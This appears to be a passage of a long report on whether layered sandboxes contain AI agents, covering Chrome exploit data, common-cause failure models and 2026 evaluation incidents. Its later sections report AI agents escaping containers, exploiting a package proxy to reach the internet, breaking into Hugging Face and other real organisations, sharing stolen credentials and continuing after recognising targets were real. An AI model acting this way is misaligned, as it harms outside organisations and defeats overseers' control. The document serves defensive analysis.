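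Three Chrome updates in 2026 fixed about 100 times as many flaws as attackers are known to have exploited in the browser all year. One September update fixed 230. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 353 fixes in an October release, and credits some of the critical discoveries to researchers using AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. In December, Arntz (2026) reported in *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* that another update fixed 229 flaws, 21 of them critical.

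The surge in discovered flaws has not so far brought a surge in exploited zero-days, as it should have if attackers exploited a fixed share of all flaws. The number of exploited zero-days probably depends more on how many flaws attackers need, and how many of their attacks someone notices, than on how many flaws Chrome contains.

### Which boundary each Chrome flaw crossed

A zero-day in Chrome can let an attacker run code inside the sandbox, get code out of it, or do both. The 16 from 2025 and 2026 divide as follows:

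| Year | Code inside the sandbox | A way out | Known to do both | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 (CVE-2025-5419) | 3 (CVE-2025-2783, CVE-2025-6558, CVE-2025-14174) | 0 | 4 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 5 (CVE-2026-2441, CVE-2026-11645, CVE-2026-85046, CVE-2026-87491, CVE-2026-125350) | 0 | 0 | 3 (CVE-2026-3909, CVE-2026-3910, CVE-2026-5281) |

The four unclear flaws from 2025 probably weren't escapes, because Charrier and colleagues don't include them in their account of that year's sandbox escapes. One of the unclear flaws from 2026, CVE-2026-5281, is in Chrome's graphics layer. Kovacs writes in *Exploited Zero-Day Among 21 Vulnerabilities Patched in Chrome* that attackers often use flaws of that type either to run code or to escape the sandbox.

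Chrome's own list of zero-days doesn't include every sandbox escape. In 2025 attackers also got out of Chrome through CVE-2025-48543, a flaw in Android, and CVE-2025-27038, a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics software. That brings the year's known escapes to five, only three of which count as Chrome zero-days.

The empty column for 2026 may have a similar explanation. Kovacs, in *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*, thinks attackers probably combined CVE-2026-11645 with an escape. If they did, the escape could be one of the three unclear flaws, a flaw in another company's product, or one that defenders haven't found. The table therefore doesn't show that the outer boundary held all year.

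The inner boundary clearly didn't hold. Google fixed CVE-2026-11645 about six weeks after an anonymous researcher reported it. CVE-2026-85046 took 30 days to fix, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*, and CVE-2026-87491 took 33 days, according to Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). CVE-2026-125350 took only three days, according to Bailey's *CVE-2026-125350* (2026).

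Two of those periods overlapped. With the overlap counted once, there were about 80 days in 2026 when Google knew of a flaw inside the sandbox but hadn't yet released the fix. Attackers used each of these flaws at some point. Even someone who installed every update immediately would have been vulnerable for more than a fifth of the year. The true figure is probably higher, because each flaw existed before anyone reported it and the calculation leaves out the other four flaws. Google doesn't say when the attacks began, so they may not have covered all of those days.

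On those days the outer boundary was users' main protection against anyone who could exploit the flaw. This benefit of layering doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities, because an attacker who can get into the renderer still needs a way out of it to take over the computer.

### An outer boundary that failed against real targets

In March 2025 attackers could escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows through a flaw, CVE-2025-2783. Charrier and colleagues include it among the year's zero-days, which means even a fully updated browser was vulnerable.

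The flaw let code running in the renderer get into more privileged processes, so the attackers must have had another way to take over the renderer first. The same version of Chrome could be open to this escape on Windows but not on other operating systems, because the flaw was specific to Windows.

Charrier and colleagues identify every flaw in two exploit chains that attackers used. Each chain consists of a flaw in the Chrome renderer, one in a phone's graphics software, and one in the phone's kernel or a kernel driver.

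| Chain | Inside the renderer | Out of the renderer | Kernel or driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with Mali graphics | CVE-2025-5419 | CVE-2025-6558 | CVE-2025-38352 |
| Phones with Qualcomm graphics | CVE-2024-0519 | CVE-2025-27038 | CVE-2023-33106 |

Two chains are documented from end to end, and there were probably more. The other three escapes of 2025 affected Windows, Android and Apple devices, and an attacker has to get into the renderer before using an escape. If each escape belonged to a separate chain, attackers used at least five chains that year. Some chains may have shared a renderer flaw, which would make them less separate than they look.

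The Qualcomm chain is odd because its flaws have CVE numbers from three different years. Attackers may have already been using it in 2023 or early 2024, and defenders took until 2025 to identify the middle link. Or attackers may have used it later, against phones that hadn't received the older fixes. In that case, they would have needed only one zero-day to get through three boundaries, because slow updates had left the other two open.

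A chain of exploits fails as soon as the target gets a fix for any one of them, so longer chains are harder to maintain. Suppose each exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, as Ablon and Bogart found for their private collection, and is equally likely to stop working at any time. A chain of two independent exploits would then last about 3.5 years on average, and a chain of three about 2.3 years. The attacker could replace only the broken exploit, so extra layers create recurring work for the attacker but don't block attacks permanently.

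### What the outer layer adds to the price

Google's rewards give a rough idea of how much harder it is to get out of the sandbox than to run code inside it. The older rules set these maximum payments:

| Where the attacker's code runs | With a working exploit | Basic report |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the renderer | $55,000 | $7,000 |
| Graphics or network process | $85,000 | $10,000 |
| Outside any sandbox | $250,000 | $25,000 |

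The larger amounts assume that the attacker already controls the renderer. If a researcher's attack started from a web page, Google would add the renderer reward, for a maximum total of $305,000. Judged by these rewards, the outer boundary made a successful attack 5.5 times as expensive.

That figure is a poor estimate of the cost to an attacker. An escape does more harm than code stuck in a renderer, so Google has reason to pay more for it even if it's no harder to find. Attackers also sell to different buyers at different prices. And a cost ratio can't be converted into a failure probability, because making attacks 5.5 times as expensive might stop nearly every criminal but hardly any intelligence agencies.

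In spring 2026, Google cut the base reward for memory errors, the most common serious kind of flaw in browsers, to $500 because AI tools were finding so many. It still paid up to $250,000 for a full chain, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also stopped paying extra for running code in the renderer and moved its rewards towards more complex flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. In October it raised the base reward to $2,000, with $4,000 for certain flaws in more privileged processes, according to Gangwar's (2026) *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*.

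The effect is visible in the rewards for the zero-days. Google paid $55,000 for CVE-2026-11645, reported in late April, which was the old maximum for running code inside the renderer. It paid $1,000 and $2,500 for two flaws reported in August that allowed the same thing. Part of the difference may reflect how much work each researcher submitted, since the old rules paid far more for a working exploit. But attackers used all three flaws, so a small reward doesn't mean a flaw is harmless.

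The first $250,000 reward for a full chain under the new rules suggests that AI has made the outer boundary easier to cross, as well as the inner one. The reward went to XBOW, a security company whose researchers used an OpenAI model, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*. They built the chain in six days in August 2026, whereas their previous submission had taken two months. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that before language models a full chain would have taken a team of four people six to nine months.

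On those figures, building a full chain had become 30 to 45 times faster. XBOW has a commercial interest in making its methods look fast, and one success doesn't establish a typical time, but Google's payment confirms that the chain was real. Google's reward for a full chain has stayed near the old level, while the work needed to build one appears to have fallen sharply. Anyone who used the reward to measure the outer layer's strength would now overestimate it.

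### What browsers can say about layering in general

Layering has made attacks on browsers harder and probably rarer. Attackers need more flaws, and an exploit chain stops working when any one of them is fixed. Attackers also increasingly target other software, such as operating systems, which accounted for 39 zero-days in 2025, up from 31 the year before. But new chains keep appearing, so an operator with two good layers should expect fewer successful attacks, but still some.

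We can't estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds from the public record. The number of detected attacks depends on how many attempts there were, what share succeeded, and what share of the successes defenders noticed. For example, defenders would detect two chains if half of 20 attempts succeeded and they noticed one success in five, or if 1% of 2,000 attempts succeeded and they noticed one success in ten. The success rate is 50 times higher in the first case.

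Attackers also fail mostly in private, because they can test a chain on their own computers and launch it only once it works. By then, it may succeed against most unpatched targets, however many layers it has to cross. The extra layers prevent attacks earlier, by making some attackers give up before they have anything to launch. Multiplying failure probabilities describes this badly, because it treats each launch as a new random trial.

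In 2025 there were five known sandbox escapes and at most five Chrome zero-days that could have given code execution inside the sandbox. If the outer boundary stopped nine in ten attackers who had compromised the renderer, and all of them attacked even without a way out of the sandbox, we would expect about ten exploited renderer flaws for every exploited escape. The lower ratio hints that the two layers do not fail independently, since attackers who could compromise the renderer could apparently often escape the sandbox too.

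The near-equality could also arise because a renderer flaw alone is worth so little that attackers rarely use one without an escape. The numbers are also tiny, and for 2026 they are five flaws inside the sandbox and no confirmed escapes. Still, it is hard to believe that the layers fail independently, given who is involved in the attacks. Charrier and colleagues attribute more of 2025's zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies supply exploits to their customers, so a customer with little skill can buy a way through several layers at once.

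A more basic difference between a browser and an agent's sandbox is that an attacker on the web needs a first exploit to run arbitrary code in the renderer, whereas a programming agent can do so from the start. Only the browser's outer boundary is therefore directly comparable to the layers around an agent. An agent confined by that boundary alone could have escaped using only a flaw like CVE-2025-2783.

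Browsers also get fixed unusually quickly. Chrome downloads fixes automatically, although Bailey notes that they take effect only after the user restarts the browser and that Google releases them over days or weeks. Some agent sandboxes have kept the same version of their isolation software for more than a year. For their operators, Chrome's record is closer to a best case than an average one.

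## Why layers fail together

In browsers, attackers who can take over the renderer can apparently often escape the sandbox too. The layers around an AI agent are also likely to fail together, for four main reasons. They may depend on the same component. Their developers may have made similar mistakes. One operator usually configures and updates all of them, and an attacker uses the same skills against each one.

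Several layers can fail together when one fault, component, mistake or ability defeats them all. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Even a rare common cause can affect the overall risk of failure more than the number of layers does.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model from reliability engineering. Suppose each layer fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures come from a cause that defeats every layer at once. The rest happen independently. Two layers then both fail with probability

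βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance of the common cause, and ((1 − β)p)² is the chance that both layers fail separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Two independent layers would fail together with probability 0.0001. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the pair is therefore about 11 times as likely to fail as the product rule predicts. The gap grows with each extra layer:

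| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The risk can't fall below βp, which is 0.001 here, however many layers there are. Adding a third layer lowers the risk by about 7%, compared with 99% under the product rule. Cutting β to 0.01 would lower the two-layer risk to about 0.0002, so removing a shared weakness would help far more than adding a layer.

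In practice, a common cause doesn't always defeat every layer. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) describes the more flexible Atwood model, in which a shock hits the whole system and each component may or may not survive. Suppose a shock comes with probability 0.002 and each layer then has an independent 50% chance of failing. The probability that shocks defeat a given layer is 0.001, as in the table. The probability that they defeat two layers together is 0.0005, and for three it is 0.00025. Each extra layer still helps, but only halves the risk from shocks.

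Atwood's model has only three parameters, however large the system is. Its main weakness is that they are hard to match to observations. β is also hard to match to observations for isolation layers, because a CVE list records flaws in products and provides little evidence of how often a whole stack fails.

### One component under several layers

The clearest case of layers failing together is several filters enforced by one kernel, such as seccomp, SELinux and AppArmor. For an attack that takes over that kernel, β is close to 1.

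The example stack is less clear-cut. The guest and the host both run Linux, and KVM is part of the host's kernel. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that copying a component also copies its design faults, so two identical kernels contain the same flaws. But one flaw won't necessarily open both boundaries. A program in the container can make system calls to the guest's kernel but not the host's, so it can't use most container-breaking flaws to cross the virtual machine boundary. A flaw in KVM can't be used against a guest kernel that isn't running its own virtual machines. The danger is a flaw in code that both boundaries expose. Networking code is a likely place for one, although PwnEscape, which was in the host's networking code, isn't necessarily a way out of a container too.

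Running identical copies of software can be surprisingly good protection against accidental failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, in which two loosely connected machines ran the same software. The pair tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only in particular conditions and the two machines weren't in exactly the same state. An attacker can undo much of this benefit by deliberately recreating those conditions.

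Running a different operating system in the guest would reduce the overlap. Garcia and colleagues compared published vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems over 18 years and found that several combinations shared few of them. They warned that gaps and errors in the vulnerability database limit the conclusions that can be drawn from it. Because they compared different operating systems, their result doesn't apply to running Linux inside Linux.

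All the layers on one machine also share its processor. Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. It could leak data between ordinary programs and from a host to its guests, so containers and virtual machines were exposed at the same time. Flaws like this normally leak information without giving the attacker control, but a leaked password may be all an agent needs. Software changes have reduced the risk, but they slow machines somewhat and protect only operators who leave them switched on.

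Littlewood and colleagues say that design faults in processors are known to be common, and that Airbus and Boeing have both used different kinds of processor in an aircraft's redundant computers. An agent's sandbox can't use this protection while all its layers run on one machine. Even separate hardware can share a weakness. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

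### Similar mistakes by separate developers

Layers can also fail together when they share no code. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer. The technique depends on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested that decade.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at universities in Virginia and California to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

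The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

A stack of isolation layers is like two versions of a program run as a pair that fails only when both versions fail. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that such a pair would, on average, have failed about 54 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the pair would have failed about 1,900 times less often. The second version was well worth having, but multiplying the versions' failure rates would have overstated its benefit about 36-fold.

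Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other versions.

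Critics of the experiment can fairly object that the programmers were students, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and everyone worked on one problem. Some supporters of the technique made stronger criticisms, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work. But the result has other support, as the original paper cites a finding that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had common faults.

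### Why separate work doesn't produce separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

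P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule predicts that two programs will fail together at a rate equal to the square of the average failure rate. The true rate is higher by the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. A single program then fails 0.5% of the time on average, and the product rule predicts that two will fail together 0.0025% of the time. The true rate is 0.25%, which is 100 times higher.

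Eckhardt and Lee proved that two programs written separately for the same task fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never come up. Using separate teams, offices and employers doesn't change this, because the difficulty comes from the task.

The runc flaws of November 2025 fit this pattern, because two separate runtimes, crun and youki, appear to have had similar flaws. A container and a hypervisor do different jobs, so they probably share fewer difficulties than 27 versions of one program do. But they may still share some, such as handling files that the isolated program controls.

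Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five AI coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

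Pairs of programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or came from different coding systems. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different coding systems, the figure was 87 of 158, or 55%, slightly below the 65% for pairs from the same system. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the most common mistake was a geometry error. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

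Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. An attacker can defeat a voting trio more easily than a stack of layers, because the trio fails when any two of its members do. The results also come from one small task, so they don't give a value of β for isolation software. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't count two layers as independent just because different AI systems wrote them.

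Testing can't easily show whether very reliable layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 trials and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million trials. By the rule of three, an operator would need about three million trials without a joint failure to show that the joint failure rate is no higher than one in a million.

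### One operator for the whole stack

The same organisation usually runs every layer, so its habits affect all of them. Suppose half of all operators install fixes after a week and half after 90 days, and each of two layers has two usable escapes a year. A customer who doesn't know which kind of operator they have would expect each layer to be open to a published escape 21% of the time. Multiplying the two layers' figures gives 4.6% for both being open at once, but the true average is 7.7%, because operators who are slow to patch one layer are also slow to patch the other.

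The update schedule matters even when the customer knows the operator's habits. Imagine an operator that updates each layer every six months, again with two usable escapes a year per layer. Each layer is open about 37% of the time. How often both are open depends on the timing:

| Update schedule | Both layers open |
|---|---|
| Both on the same day | 17% |
| Timing unrelated | 14% |
| Alternating, one every three months | 12% |

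If the operator updates both layers on the same day, both are out of date just before the next update. Alternating the updates does slightly better than independence, because one layer has always been updated fairly recently. The differences are small, and an operator would gain much more by updating both layers every month.

Default settings can weaken a boundary in more than one way. The agent sandbox Arrakis combined an old hypervisor version with a default image that allowed nested virtualization, so an operator who accepted the defaults got both weaknesses in the virtual machine boundary.

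Layers can also fail together because they share a password. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers turn names into addresses. Physically destroying all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of destroying one, and so would guessing 13 well-chosen passwords. But if one defect gave access to every server, attacking all 13 would take hardly any more effort than attacking one. The protection gained from having 13 servers therefore depends on the attack. An operator who gives several layers the same administrator password creates a similar shared weakness, even if the software has no flaws.

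### One attacker for every layer

An attacker's skill may be the most important common cause of failure, because it affects even layers that share nothing else. Some security specialists object to using probabilities here, arguing that attackers act deliberately and know what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both sides still face uncertainty, since the attacker doesn't fully know the system and its owner doesn't know what the attacker will do or when an attack will succeed.

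Eckhardt and Lee's equation applies to attackers as well as inputs. Suppose 90% of attackers can cross any given layer with probability 0.01, and the other 10% can do it with probability 0.9. On average, an attacker crosses a layer with probability 0.099. The product rule predicts that an attacker crosses two layers with probability 0.0098. Adding the variance in crossing probability between attackers, 0.0713, gives the true figure of 0.081.

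| Layers | Predicted from the average | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.081 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.00097 | 0.073 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.000096 | 0.066 | 683 |

All three layers fail together about 75 times as often as multiplying their average failure rates would suggest. The skilled tenth of attackers cause nearly all of these failures, and the layers stop almost everyone else. Crossing one layer is strong evidence of skill. It raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 10% to 91%, so the next layer fails with probability 0.82 rather than the average of 0.099.

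For an operator running a particular AI model, the two groups represent uncertainty about that model. There might be a 10% chance that it is good enough to cross most layers, in which case every copy of it would be too. If 1,000 attempts at three layers each came from a different attacker, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If they all come from the same model, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, because the model either has the skill or lacks it. An escape is therefore less likely when every attempt comes from one model, but if one happens, many more are likely to follow.

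Recent tests show how quickly models can go from weak to strong at escaping isolation. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models on containers with deliberately added weaknesses. A model released in November 2025 succeeded in 56% of runs, while one announced in April 2026 solved every task at least once. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, the security firm Trail of Bits counts three escapes by an OpenAI model from a virtual machine at three successive patch levels, but says the earliest attempt locked up the host before it could finish.

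Neither test measured how strongly success against one layer predicts success against another, and the two tests involved different layers and mostly different models. But they show that AI systems have become capable against both containers and virtual machines within the same year, which should worry operators who rely on both.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) includes a model of simultaneous failures that fits layered containment well. Each component has its own tolerance for stress, and one shared process puts stress on all of them. Components fail one at a time when the stress rises smoothly, but several can fail at once when it jumps. The release of a much more capable AI model could be such a jump and defeat layers that had each held for years. Nobody could have predicted this from a long record of separate failures under weaker attackers.

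Skill at breaking one layer won't always carry over to the next. If one tenth of attackers were experts on containers and a different tenth were experts on virtual machines, with the same probabilities as before, an attacker would cross both layers with a probability of about 0.002, a fifth of what the product rule predicts. Human attackers specialise, but they can also buy or share exploits, and an AI model that improves at finding flaws in code is likely to improve against many kinds of software. Specialisation is therefore a weaker defence against AI agents than against individual people.

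### How different designs can beat independence

That example shows that correlation can also work in the defender's favour. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program comes from the same pool of programmers using the same methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) instead let each version come from a different method, with its own difficult inputs. They showed that such versions can, in theory, achieve "better than independent failure behavior".

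Littlewood and Strigini apply the idea to security. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that layer A fails against attack x, and θ_B(x) the chance that layer B does. If Q_A and Q_B are their average failure probabilities:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to defeat both layers, and negative if attacks that defeat one tend to fail against the other. For two layers with identical strengths and weaknesses, it equals Eckhardt and Lee's variance.

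Suppose there are two equally common types of attack. Layer A fails 18% of the time against type 1 and 2% of the time against type 2, so it fails 10% of the time on average. The operator can pair it with either of two layers that also fail 10% of the time on average:

| Choice for layer B | Fails against type 1 | Fails against type 2 | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as A | 18% | 2% | 1.64% |
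| Opposite weakness | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |

The product rule gives 1% in both cases. Two layers with opposite weaknesses fail together less than a quarter as often as two with the same weakness. The advantage is larger against an attacker who chooses the best type of attack. That attacker gets through 3.24% of the time when the layers share a weakness, and still 0.36% of the time when their weaknesses are opposite.

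Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers diverse. Designers can keep teams and equipment apart, which at best gives independence. They can require different methods, such as different algorithms for the same job, in the hope that each method will have difficulty with different parts of it. Or they can choose each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. This last approach, called tailored diversity, requires fairly detailed knowledge of how each layer fails.

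gVisor's Sentry is a partial example. Its language prevents the most common memory errors, so it should be relatively strong against a kind of attack that often works on the Linux kernel behind it, which is mostly in C. It still needs protection from logical mistakes, such as confused file paths, which the language doesn't prevent.

Evidence that engineers can achieve negative correlation is limited. Littlewood and Strigini cite one experiment on methods for finding software faults in which a combination did better than independence would predict. But in studies of separately written programs, the covariance has sometimes been much larger than the product of the individual failure probabilities. In Knight and Leveson's data, covariance accounts for about 97% of the joint failures of an average pair. Without measurements of how each layer performs against each type of attack, a designer can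 aim for complementary weaknesses but can't reliably estimate the joint failure rate.

### The same question about alignment techniques

Dung and Mai check seven techniques for making AI models behave safely against seven conditions that could make the techniques fail. For example, a model might pretend early in training to share its developers' aims, AI systems might collude, or judging an answer might turn out to be nearly as hard as producing it.

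Several widely used techniques have almost the same weaknesses. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on another AI's ratings. They can also use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, known as weak-to-strong training. Less established approaches include debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, in which developers alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai's ratings give these overlaps:

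| Pair of techniques | Shared weaknesses, out of seven |
|---|---|
| AI ratings and weak-to-strong training | 6 |
| Human ratings and AI ratings | 5 |
| Human ratings and debate | 4 |
| Human ratings and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Every weakness of human ratings is also a weakness of AI ratings, so by this measure, adding AI ratings to human ratings covers none of those weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The one weakness they clearly share is that a model may generalize dangerously from its safety training in new situations. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness.

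These ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. In their table, they rate iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they warn that it may be prone to both. The overlaps also don't show how likely a shared weakness is to matter, so they can't serve as values of β.

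Filters around a chatbot can also fail together. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an input that defeats a chatbot may also defeat an AI judge from the same model family. Input and output filters may also both miss a request in Telugu written in the Latin alphabet, so multiplying their failure rates measured in English would understate the risk that both fail.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in familiar ways. If an existing protection fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, and only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently, leaves a 2% chance.

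## Ways out that bypass the layers: permitted services and misconfiguration

Layers that fail independently help only against an agent that has to go through them. Agents usually need some contact with the outside, if only to install software. In 2026 several agents reached other organisations' systems through a permitted service or through a connection that someone had left open by mistake.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

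In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and looking for its answers. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

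In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a design much like the example stack. Each run had its own container inside a virtual machine, and separate controls limited its network access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that installing packages this way was the only network access the test allowed.

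On 8 May an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but by 26 May others had succeeded. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and put a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

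| Boundary | What happened | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Package service, original version | held at first, then gave way | 8 May, 26 May |
| Package service, rebuilt version | gave way | 8 July |
| Container | gave way to two agents separately | 9 July |
| Outbound network controls | blocked one of those agents, which then got round them through the package service | 9 July |
| Hugging Face's production systems | gave way | 11–13 July |
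| Machine hosting the package service | gave way | 19 July |

The agents that escaped their containers on 9 July gained full control of the surrounding virtual machines, so configuration was not the only failure. But other agents had reached the internet the day before, so agents evidently didn't need that control to get out. OpenAI's timeline lists no escape through a hypervisor. Of the layers in the example stack, the container failed, the proxy failed repeatedly, and the virtual machine boundary apparently held but made little difference.

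At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, and used it to relay their traffic. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so this is another case in which an isolation layer held but did not stop the attack.

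On 19 July, agents used a more familiar route, getting from a container to the host through an already public Linux kernel flaw on the machine hosting the package service. The open share q measures this risk. That day agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents' activity against its own infrastructure didn't contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

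### Alerts that did not stop the runs

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the package service, yet cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

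The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, 11 and a half days after agents got back onto the internet and 54 days after they first reached it through the package service. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but did not know whose. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

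Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to start shutting down the runs, and during that time agents took over the machine hosting the package service. Babcock and colleagues had expected detection to give developers time to act before a system broke the next layer. Here the monitoring produced alerts, but people misjudged them or acted too slowly.

The package service also connected runs that should have been separate. Agents used it to leave one another messages containing credentials and what they had learned. Even runs in separate containers could therefore learn from earlier ones, as in Lohn's model of an attacker that remembers. The research model had also been trained while agents could reach the internet through the service, so it may have learned some of this behaviour before the test.

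The agents had a strong reason to keep looking for another way to finish their tasks. Among ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Its outbound controls and its package service weren't independent, because the controls had to let the service's traffic through. The controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet directly, but not through the service. Many workloads also shared one login for the service. OpenAI argues that independent controls would force agents to get past all of them at once. Independent controls would have no shared components, but a model that is good at finding flaws would still be a common cause of failure for all of them.

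### One test environment, four AI companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break through any isolation layer to get out.

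The three incidents ended differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7:** four runs attacked the same company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude continued even after recognising that the system was real.
- **Claude Mythos 5:** one run published a malicious software package. It was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.
- **An internal research model:** one run broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

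Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. The company's first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so this break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious, which left the total at four incidents in seven runs.

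In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September it revised this explanation, saying that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that Claude had acted recklessly. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Both explanations can be right, because harm requires both a way out and an agent that uses it.

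Three other companies had the same problem at Irregular:

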